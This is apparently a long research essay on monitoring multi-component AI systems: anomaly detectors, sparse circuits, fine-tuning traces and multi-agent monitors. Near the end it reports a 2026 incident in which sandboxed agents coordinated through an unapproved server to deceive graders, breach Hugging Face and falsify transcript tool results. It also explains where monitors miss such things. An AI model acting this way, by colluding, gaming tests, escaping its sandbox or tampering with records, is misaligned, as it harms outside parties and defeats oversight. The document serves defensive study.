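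Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases. It needs only examples of normal work, whereas the activation probes in Google's Gemini need labelled examples of the harm they detect. A component with one job should have fewer normal ways of working, which might make unusual ones easier to notice.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). He imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In trusted cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is still there. In a new case, a thief might replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The model would still predict a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason.

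Under Christiano's plan, researchers first explain why the model predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, in terms of its weights and inputs. They then test whether the same explanation covers the new case. If it doesn't, they raise an alarm, even if nobody knows what has gone wrong.

More formally, let f(x) measure some feature of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be the average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector looks at:

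deviation = f(x*) − E[f]

It then estimates how much of this deviation the normal reasons explain. It should trigger an alarm when the model processes an invoice in an unusual way, even if the invoice looks ordinary, but not when only the invoice is unusual.

Mark Xu, also of ARC, discussed an example on Daniel Filan's interview podcast, AXRP. Suppose a model checks the date before every action and plans to misbehave from day 50, but its training ends on day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds, and the alarm goes off before anyone knows what the model will do next.

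The same rule would flag a harmless model trained in 2023 the first time it saw a date in 2024. Filan raised a harder version of this problem, in which an AI military commander faces its first coup and has to think about things it has never considered. If researchers describe its normal reasoning loosely enough to include its reasoning about the coup, the description may also fit a model that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power. Xu agreed that the objection was valid.

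He considers the problem easier if the new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million clean cases, a detector could flag everything it had never seen before and still have a false positive rate of around one in a million. That figure assumes the model has few rare ways of working. A standard estimate of the chance that the next normal case brings something new is:

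chance of something new ≈ mechanisms seen exactly once / number of trusted cases

As a made-up example, suppose that in a million cases an invoice reader used 5 mechanisms exactly once each, and a general-purpose agent used 5,000 exactly once each. The false positive rates would be about 0.0005% and 0.5%, so a narrow component might suit this method better. Its inputs are also more likely to keep coming from the same distribution, although they can still drift.

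### Measuring distance from normal activity

Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Other researchers have used statistics as a substitute. They run the model on trusted cases and record its activations, the numbers that it computes at some layer. They then calculate the mean of each activation and the covariance, which describes how much the activations vary and which ones rise and fall together. A new case gets a score according to how far it is from the mean, after allowing for this normal variation. This score is the Mahalanobis distance:

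d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations for the new case, μ is the list of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix.

Suppose the invoice reader has only two activations, a and b. On trusted invoices, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The formula then becomes:

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

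| New case | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| a = 2, b = −2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

Each value is unremarkable by itself in both cases, but the second case breaks the usual pattern because one activation is high while the other is low. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.7 gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the detector flags only the second case.

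A second task can hide this anomaly. Suppose the same model also writes letters, and the two activations have a correlation of −0.9 when it does. If the detector learns from equal numbers of invoices and letters, the correlations cancel out, and both cases in the table get a distance of 2.8. About 4% of normal cases are at least that far from the mean, so flagging cases at that distance would cause too many false alarms. As with the counts of database queries, the operator could solve this by keeping a separate baseline for each task, provided the monitor can identify which task the model is doing.

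A small model has a further advantage because the detector has less to estimate. The covariance matrix for n activations contains n(n + 1)/2 different numbers, which is about 125,000 for a layer with 500 activations and 8 million for one with 4,000. The detector also needs more trusted cases than activations to use the formula without simplifying it. But a narrow component built from a foundation model has as many activations as the original model.

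### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested detectors like this on models it had made "quirky". These models answer as accurately as they can when a question mentions Alice, but follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer. The detector is trained only on Alice's questions and then has to recognise Bob's.

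In the group's first paper on these models, from December 2023, detection reached an average AUROC of 0.95. However, a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone. In a later update, EleutherAI describes a harder test with many Alice-like and Bob-like names. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then judged hard questions with new names. On Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the best detector that learned only from normal cases had an average AUROC of 0.87. The best one that also used the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94.

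*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each set of questions and compared many detectors. Some used the activations directly. Others estimated how much replacing the output of one part of the network with its average would change the answer.

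The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. These are the averages over all the detectors for eight of the ten sets of questions:

| Questions | Mistral 7B: AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
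| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of Llama's results are unfair to the detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour for the hemisphere, science and sentence questions, so there was little to detect. But it did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently for city populations and for positive and negative texts, and the detectors still did about as well as chance. (The population test had a flaw of its own. The right answers were "yes" for Alice's easy questions and "no" for her hard ones, though the detectors coped with this on Mistral.)

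Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, but they think the methods might be useful where little is at stake. In its second update, EleutherAI calls the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group gave the work lower priority.

The experiments support the basic idea in one respect. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions to which Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so no check on the answer could have distinguished them. But this is far from good enough for an alarm. If the scores for normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 4% of abnormal cases at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

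Adding more detectors of the same kind would probably not help much. The Mahalanobis detector and another method that used the same activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, and their results had a correlation of 0.97.

### What the quirky models imply about narrow components

Every model in these experiments was narrow in the sense that it had been fine-tuned on one kind of question, yet the detectors' results ranged from chance to nearly perfect. Giving a component a narrow job therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor can read its internals. The experiments also can't show whether narrowness helped, because the researchers didn't run the same test on a model that handled all the questions.

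A better guide was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were, compared with how much the activations varied overall:

separation = (distance between the two averages)² / total variance

No detector did well when this figure was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Narrowing the task might increase the separation by reducing the variance. It wouldn't help much if the two averages were already almost the same, as they would be if a component handled good and bad cases in nearly the same way.

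A company would have to test the detector on each component using known faults. The detector might work for the component that adds up an invoice but fail for the one that judges the tone of a letter. The company would also have to repeat the tests after switching to a different foundation model, since Mistral and Llama gave such different results on the same population questions.

A newer method looks more promising. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models. Christiano had suggested backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as a clean test of his idea. The method estimates how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new case. It doesn't compare activations, so it still worked in cases where an attacker had disguised them.

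Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.98 gives a detection rate of about 43% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is a large improvement, but the researchers call their evidence on anomalies other than backdoors preliminary.

### Circuits small enough to follow

A statistical detector can flag something unusual without showing what the model is doing. Some researchers want to identify circuits, the parts of a network that work together to do a particular task. This is difficult in an ordinary "dense" model because each neuron connects to many others and may take part in several unrelated tasks.

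*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with few connections depends on few inputs, which makes its role easier to work out.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, for example, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one too. For each task, they froze as many parts of the network as they could at their average values while keeping the error below a set level. The parts left unfrozen formed the circuit for that task. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit and leaving everything else in place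 badly damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then adds the matching closing mark.

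Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average. When they tested long lists, the model made the mistake they expected, as did dense models of similar ability.

An operator could use this kind of knowledge to set up an automatic check. If the invoice reader had a similar weakness with long tables, a rule could send any invoice with more than a certain number of lines to a person. The operator would know about the weakness before it caused an error, whereas an anomaly detector could flag an unusual case only after it appeared.

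However, the study compares sparse models with dense ones, both trained only on Python code. Training on one subject was evidently not enough to make the dense models' circuits as small as those in the sparse models. Narrow training might still help somewhat, but the study has no broadly trained model for comparison.

Cost is also a serious obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The small invoice model in the earlier example cost 0.1 cents per invoice, so a sparse version would cost between 10 cents and $1. Few companies would pay that for routine invoices, though some might for a component that approves very large payments.

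Reading the circuits also takes work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three they studied in detail, which they chose because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts of the network that also did other things. The researchers have not yet found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

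A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models. This supports the idea that sparsity makes a model's internals easier to read, but the study again didn't test whether a narrow task does.

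Gao and colleagues also suggest a way to study a general model without splitting it up. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They propose using this method to explain a narrow but important kind of behaviour in a general model, such as deception. So far they have tried it only on small models and simple tasks.

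### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that narrow training can make a model easier to read. It covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as bad cake-baking advice, while others had learned to give risky financial advice or hide a secret word.

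The researchers gave the original model and the fine-tuned one the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens, then took the average:

trace = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They translated this trace into words, which included "culinary" for the model trained on cakes. They also magnified the trace and added it to the model's activations while it wrote, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers magnified its trace and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

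They then asked an AI agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. Some agents received the clues from the activations, while others could only chat with the models:

| What the agent could use | General purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Clues from activations, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Clues from activations, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
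| No clues, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A company could use this method to inspect a component before installing it. For example, it could compare a fine-tuned policy checker with the foundation model it came from to see whether the traces match the seller's description. The method could also help detect emergent misalignment. For three of the six models with that problem, the agent noticed the bad training data or the odd behaviour from the clues alone.

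But the traces are easy to remove. Minder and colleagues think they result from overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model learns to keep that subject slightly active even when the text is about something else. Adding one piece of unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose. A seller with something to hide could mix in unrelated text for this reason, and an honest developer might do it to help the component handle varied inputs.

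Broader training left much weaker traces. The researchers found few or none after fine-tuning a raw model into a chat assistant, and intermediate ones after training on a wider field. This supports the claim that narrow models are easier to read, at least for finding out what they were trained on. It doesn't show that a monitor can tell when a model is doing something wrong. The trace is an average over thousands of texts, so it would look the same whether or not the invoice reader had copied an account number from hidden text.

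### Are full explanations possible?

ARC is still trying to find the explanations that Christiano wanted in 2022. He returned as its executive director in 2026 and describes its plans in *Returning to ARC*. ARC now wants to do more than raise alarms. It wants to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and then train it to behave well there too.

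Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which training does automatically. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

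These explanations would be large mathematical objects that people couldn't read. An operator would use one to estimate, for example, the probability that an investigation of this payment would find something badly wrong. That probability should rise if the model began to work towards a theft, even if the explanation contained no word like "theft". The result would be similar to a prediction check, with the expected answer coming from the model's own workings.

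When a reader asked whether a chess program would be a useful step between simple networks and language models, ARC replied that a chess program has a better-defined range of inputs, but that explaining its network would probably be "just as hard as an LLM". This counts against the idea that narrow components are easy to read, because chess is a very narrow task, yet a network that plays it extremely well may still be very complicated. If so, the difficulty depends more on how sophisticated the computation is than on how many subjects it covers. A component that judges whether a payment is fraudulent may therefore need a more complicated network than one that reads account numbers from scans, even though both are narrow.

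Another reader objected that even a complete explanation of a model wouldn't show whether it was doing what people want, because that also depends on what the user meant, what the user was allowed to ask for, and how other people would be affected. For example, an explanation could show exactly how the policy checker approved a dinner but not whether the dinner was a proper business expense. This objection is weaker for a component with a precise specification. If the task is to copy the account number from the letterhead and the explanation shows that the component took it from hidden text, the component is clearly doing the wrong thing.

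### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a narrow component with a general model on the same task. Minder and colleagues come closest, but their narrow and broad models learned different things. Johnston and colleagues gave two models the same tasks, but fine-tuned both narrowly.

A direct test would use the same invoices and the same planted faults with three models: a small model trained only on invoices, a foundation model fine-tuned on invoices, and the same foundation model given only a prompt. Each model would have the same kind of detector, trained on the same number of normal invoices and set to the same false positive rate per invoice. The researchers would then compare how many faults each detector caught.

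They should run the test on the prompted model twice, once with a baseline from all its work and once with one from invoices alone. If the detector using the invoice baseline did as well as the detectors on the two specialised readers, the company could keep its general model and sort its records by task. If the small model's detector still caught more, that would be evidence for building narrow components. The three readers would also have to be about equally accurate, since otherwise the detectors might be responding to differences in how well the models read invoices.

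## Do the failures that matter arise inside components or between them?

Suppose the invoice company divides its work further, into ten components, each with its own anomaly detector. A forged invoice arrives with a slightly unusual spelling of the supplier's name, items that only loosely match the order, an amount just under the approval limit, and a payment date that is a little early. Each detector gives it an anomaly score 1.5 standard deviations above that component's average.

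About 7% of normal jobs score that high at any given stage, so a score that high from just one of the ten detectors is not much reason to raise an alarm. But if the stages vary independently, a normal job would almost never score that high at all ten stages.

### Ten small oddities

As before, the company accepts false alarms on 0.1% of normal jobs, so each of the ten monitors gets about 0.01% and a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations. A shift of 1.5 exceeds this threshold about 1.3% of the time, which gives:

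chance that at least one monitor raises an alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.013)^10 ≈ 12%

Now suppose a single monitor adds up the ten scores. The shifts add up to 15, but independent noise partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √10 ≈ 3.16. The forged invoice is therefore 15 / 3.16 ≈ 4.74 standard deviations above the average. This monitor can use the whole 0.1% allowance, with a threshold of 3.09:

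detection rate = P(Z > 3.09 − 4.74) ≈ 95%

The joint monitor does badly when the whole anomaly is in one place. If one component shifts by 4 standard deviations and the other nine behave normally, their noise hides most of the signal:

| Monitoring arrangement | Ten components shift by 1.5 | One component shifts by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate monitors | 12% | 61% |
| One monitor of the summed scores | 95% | 3% |
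| One monitor of the summed squares of the scores | 58% | 32% |
| Separate monitors and the summed scores, sharing the allowance equally | 93% | 55% |

Squaring the scores also catches anomalies that raise some components' scores and lower others', which would cancel out in a plain sum. The last row is the most useful for a company that doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. Running both kinds of monitor lowers the detection rate by only a few percentage points compared with choosing the right one in advance.

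The 95% depends heavily on the noise being independent. A long invoice from a new supplier might raise all ten scores, even though nothing is wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, then:

standard deviation of the sum = √(10 + 90ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the joint monitor's detection rate falls to 64%, and with 0.3 it falls to 27%. The company could recover some of the lost detection by adjusting the scores for known causes of the correlation, such as invoice length.

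The calculation shows that monitoring each component by itself does not cover the whole system. It is not an argument against narrow components, because the joint monitor needs each component's own baseline to measure shifts. The joint monitor also relies on the invoice number to match up the scores.

### Where teams of agents go wrong

The calculation doesn't show which kind of fault is more common. The best evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 200 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Three imitate software companies or teams, with agents in roles such as planner and tester. Another has separate agents for services like Gmail and Spotify under a supervisor.

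Annotators read more than 150 runs from five of the systems, wrote down what had gone wrong, and gradually grouped their notes into 14 types of failure. The work was slow because each run's record averaged over 15,000 lines. To check whether the categories were clear, three annotators then labelled the same runs independently. Their agreement was low at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After several rounds of rewriting the definitions, they reached 0.88.

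The 14 types fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | An agent ignores its task or role, repeats a step, or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores what another agent told it, or doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Verification | 21.3% | The team stops too early, skips a check, or approves a wrong result |

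These shares are approximate. Another diagram in the same paper gives 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection of runs has since grown to 1,642. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories, gives 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. In all three sets of figures, misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of failures.

A third is only a rough estimate of the share of failures that arise between components, because Cemri and colleagues didn't design their groups to measure that. A monitor on one agent could notice the agent repeating a step. It could also notice the agent reasoning its way to one action and then taking another, although the researchers count this as misalignment between agents. But a missing check at the end of a run may not be any particular agent's fault.

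*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verification failure that could easily happen in the invoice system. Several agents worked in a fixed sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the sequence ended with a confident answer. Similarly, an invoice reader that can't read a smudged amount might fill in the figure from the order. The next component would then find that the invoice matches the order, and the guess would reach the payment component as a confirmed amount.

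Some failures happen without any component making a mistake. Suppose the policy checker requires extra documents from suppliers who reply slowly, and the letter-writing component sends the requests. The extra paperwork slows those suppliers further, so the checker requires even more, although both components are following their instructions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites earlier research on feedback loops and accidents of this kind, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

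Cemri and colleagues think that better models alone won't solve these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. They tried improving the agents' instructions and the structure of the teams. One change improved the results of ChatDev, a simulated software company, by 15.6%, but only a third of ChatDev's programs had been correct to begin with. They concluded that simple fixes were not enough.

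Their data have important limits as evidence about monitoring. They counted any run that missed its goal as a failure, so the shares show which failures are common rather than which do the most harm. The agents were also general models, such as GPT-4o, given different roles, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

### Monitors that cover the whole system

Several research groups have built monitors that look at all the agents together. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is trained on normal runs. It records every time an agent starts, calls a language model, uses a tool or finishes. It then turns this log into two sequences, one of measurements such as each agent's running time and number of tool calls, and one of numerical summaries of what the agents wrote.

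An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, processes each sequence. Because the researchers train it on normal runs, it should reconstruct normal runs well and unusual ones badly:

anomaly score = difference between the original sequence and its reconstruction

A third autoencoder combines the compressed versions of both sequences, which lets it notice when what the agents write doesn't fit what they do.

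The researchers built or adapted seven applications, including a trip planner and a property adviser, and ran each one normally more than 2,000 times. For each test they used 200 runs, half of them faulty. They compared the combined detector with GPT-4o, which read each agent's input and output separately and judged whether anything was wrong:

| Fault | GPT-4o on each agent: detection rate | GPT-4o on each agent: false positive rate | LumiMAS on the whole run: detection rate | LumiMAS on the whole run: false positive rate |
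|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 21% | 6% | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 93% | 11% | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 90% | 49% | 84% | 24% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 97% | 87% | 94% | 6% |
| False documents in a database | 89% | 30% | 61% | 65% |

The whole-run detector did better overall on three of the five faults. Its clearest success was with the malicious web page, which sent an agent through a series of useless links and so changed how long the run took and how often the agent used its tools. GPT-4o caught nearly all of these attacks too, but it also raised an alarm on 87% of normal runs.

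GPT-4o did much better on bias, which a reader can often recognise in a single answer. It also did better on false documents, where LumiMAS flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. A version of LumiMAS that used only the text caught 71% of the false-document runs, with a false positive rate of 28%. Adding measurements of running time and tool use made detection worse, probably because the false documents barely affected those measurements. The summed scores also become less reliable when only one component behaves abnormally.

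The comparison changes two things at once. LumiMAS monitors the whole run and has learned from thousands of normal examples, while GPT-4o monitors one agent at a time and has no baseline. To find out how much the wider view helps, researchers would have to train the same autoencoder on each agent separately and compare the results, but Solomon and colleagues didn't report such a test.

The combined detector's average false positive rate was 26.7%, far too high for a company that processes thousands of invoices. Having a language model review the alarms reduced false positives by about 60% on average, which would still leave roughly one in ten normal runs flagged. But LumiMAS took less than 0.06 seconds per run on average, compared with more than 8 seconds for the language-model judges, so it could be useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely.

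### Combining local and global checks

Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *MAStitch*, tried combining the two views. Several of them had also worked on LumiMAS, and they used its recorded runs. Their monitor needs no training. It gives a language model one agent's log, along with that agent's role, task and permitted tools, and asks for a score from 0 to 100 and a short summary. A second language model reads the scores and summaries from all the agents and estimates how likely it is that something has gone wrong with the system. The alarm goes off if either number is too high:

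alarm if (score for one agent ≥ V) or (confidence for the whole system ≥ C)

This detector is close to the last row of the calculation above, because it can catch one serious departure or many small ones. Across six kinds of fault, it detected 88.2% of the faulty runs, with a false positive rate of 7.8%. When an attack made agents' output unreadable to force them to repeat work, it caught 90% of the attacked runs with no false alarms in 100 normal ones, while a simpler language-model judge caught 14%. For insecure code, it caught 87% of the faulty runs but also flagged 31% of the normal ones.

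The simpler judge was slightly better at finding false documents and false information in the user's request. Vaknin and colleagues also didn't test the local and global parts separately, so their results can't show how much each contributes.

When the monitor wasn't told the agents' roles, tasks and tools, its detection rate fell to 78.3% and its false positive rate rose to 10.0%. This is modest evidence that clearly defined components help a monitor, because somebody has already written down what each one should do. A general-purpose agent's role would be harder to describe usefully. But when the researchers also took away the monitor's internet search, its detection rate recovered to 83.8%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

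Because the second model reads only summaries, this design can lose information in the same way as a team of agents. If the local check doesn't mention an early payment date, the global check can't combine it with the other oddities. An operator could reduce this risk by giving the second model the raw measurements as well. Reading everything also took the monitor about 60,000 tokens and more than 12 seconds per run, which may be acceptable for a large payment but not for every small one.

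### Following the path between components

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a graph in which each agent or tool is a point and each message or tool call is an arrow between two points. Its monitor checks the points for agents that act outside their roles and the arrows for suspicious messages. It also compares whole paths with a library of dangerous ones, because a path can do damage even when every step looks harmless.

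If a path looks suspicious, the monitor checks its points and arrows again with a lower threshold for raising an alarm, so a message that looked only slightly odd the first time may now raise one. If the monitor still finds nothing, it sends the case to a person. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence because it avoids the extra false alarms that the lower threshold would cause if it applied to every job.

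The first test system was an email assistant made up of a classifier, a summariser and an agent that writes replies. The monitor detected two attacks, in which a malicious email made the assistant send a false reply or reveal private information. It had to examine message content and tool-call details as well as the path, because legitimate replies took the same path. The second system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, has an orchestrator and general-purpose abilities. In that system, the monitor traced an attack from the user's request to the agent that ran the harmful code.

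He and colleagues report no detection rate or false positive rate, so these examples show that the method can work but not how reliably. They also wrote the attacks themselves, and acknowledge that treating every unfamiliar path as an attack would cause many false alarms.

They also explain why the arrangement of components matters. If the components always run in the same order, a monitor can compare each run with a known path and find the stage where it went wrong. An orchestrator that chooses a new path each time makes this much harder. It can also cause a failure by giving bad instructions to components that then follow them correctly. The original invoice system, with its five components in a fixed order, is therefore easier to monitor as a whole than a system where an orchestrator chooses the path through equally narrow components.

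### Harm spread over several subtasks

A harmful goal can also be split into subtasks that each look harmless. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) tested this with 4,634 tasks, including question answering, image generation and general agent work. An attacker, rather than the system's designer, split the goals. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, because the model's safeguards mainly checked the latest request for harm.

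A small monitor that evaluated the accumulated sequence after each new subtask defended successfully in 93% of cases. It outperformed several established alternatives and cost much less to run. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks to distract it. The paper calls the problem "surprisingly easy" to guard against with such a monitor.

This is encouraging for joint monitoring, but only if somebody has the whole sequence. If an orchestrator sends the subtasks to separate components, joining the logs by invoice number might not be enough, because the subtasks could belong to different invoices or arrive on different days. The company would also have to group the subtasks by the person or account that requested them. A monitor that stops most attacks may still raise many false alarms, because ordinary projects also consist of many small requests that make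 sense only together.

### The isolation that failed

Narrow components are supposed to exchange information only through interfaces the operator knows about. A similar assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could exploit software security flaws. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, which were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from one another.

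OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that around 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish account of the investigation.

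The agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for each other. Nobody had treated the server as an interface between them. Each agent had a legitimate reason to contact it, so a monitor that had only a list of permitted connections would have flagged nothing.

OpenAI's monitors did notice other signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes several occasions on which people had some of the evidence:

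| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent use a message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
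| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the overloaded server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | OpenAI investigated, stopped the test and connected it to the attack the next day |

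OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice.

Other staff had already come across the message board, but the people leading the response in early July didn't know about it or understand how important the communication was. An alert about one server or one test run showed them only part of what was happening. By the time the traffic brought the server down, the agents had been cooperating for weeks. A monitor that counted how many supposedly unconnected agents were writing to the same place might have revealed their cooperation much earlier.

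But OpenAI found that the individual agents were often explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on staff use of coding agents, not on research tests like this one. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In early tests, a separate model that reviews risky tool calls also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

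If that is right, monitors on individual agents could have caught much of the attack, so the incident is a poor example of harm that appears only when harmless parts are combined. Communication between the agents mattered because it let one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others. But OpenAI made these claims after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

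The agents also tried to interfere with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those in the investigators' data, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples the investigators found were tests, easy to spot. Agents changed some other logs, but the investigators didn't see them alter the original source of the transcripts. A joint monitor can connect events across a system only if the components can't rewrite its records. He and colleagues assume that their monitor and the system it runs on are secure.

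These were general-purpose agents, not narrow components. They could run programs, install software and work on a problem for a long time, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the activity came from a single internal research model, with about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar histories, similar goals and repeated contact, which are some of the conditions Drexler expected to make collusion easier. Many also had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

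An invoice reader that can only turn a scan into a record couldn't have joined in, so the incident supports giving components few permissions. It also shows that an operator can't rely on a diagram of the intended interfaces, though it doesn't show that narrow components would collude. OpenAI thinks the models probably learned to look for other agents from training in which they used an official tool to collaborate. If so, developers who train components to work together through approved interfaces may also make them more likely to use unapproved ones.

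The invoice company should therefore look for every place where one component can write something that another can read. For example, the invoice reader might need to look up suppliers in a shared database. If it can also add notes there, and the letter-writing component can read them, information can pass between the two without going through a monitored interface. The company can remove the invoice reader's permission to write to the database, or record the notes and monitor them like any other message.
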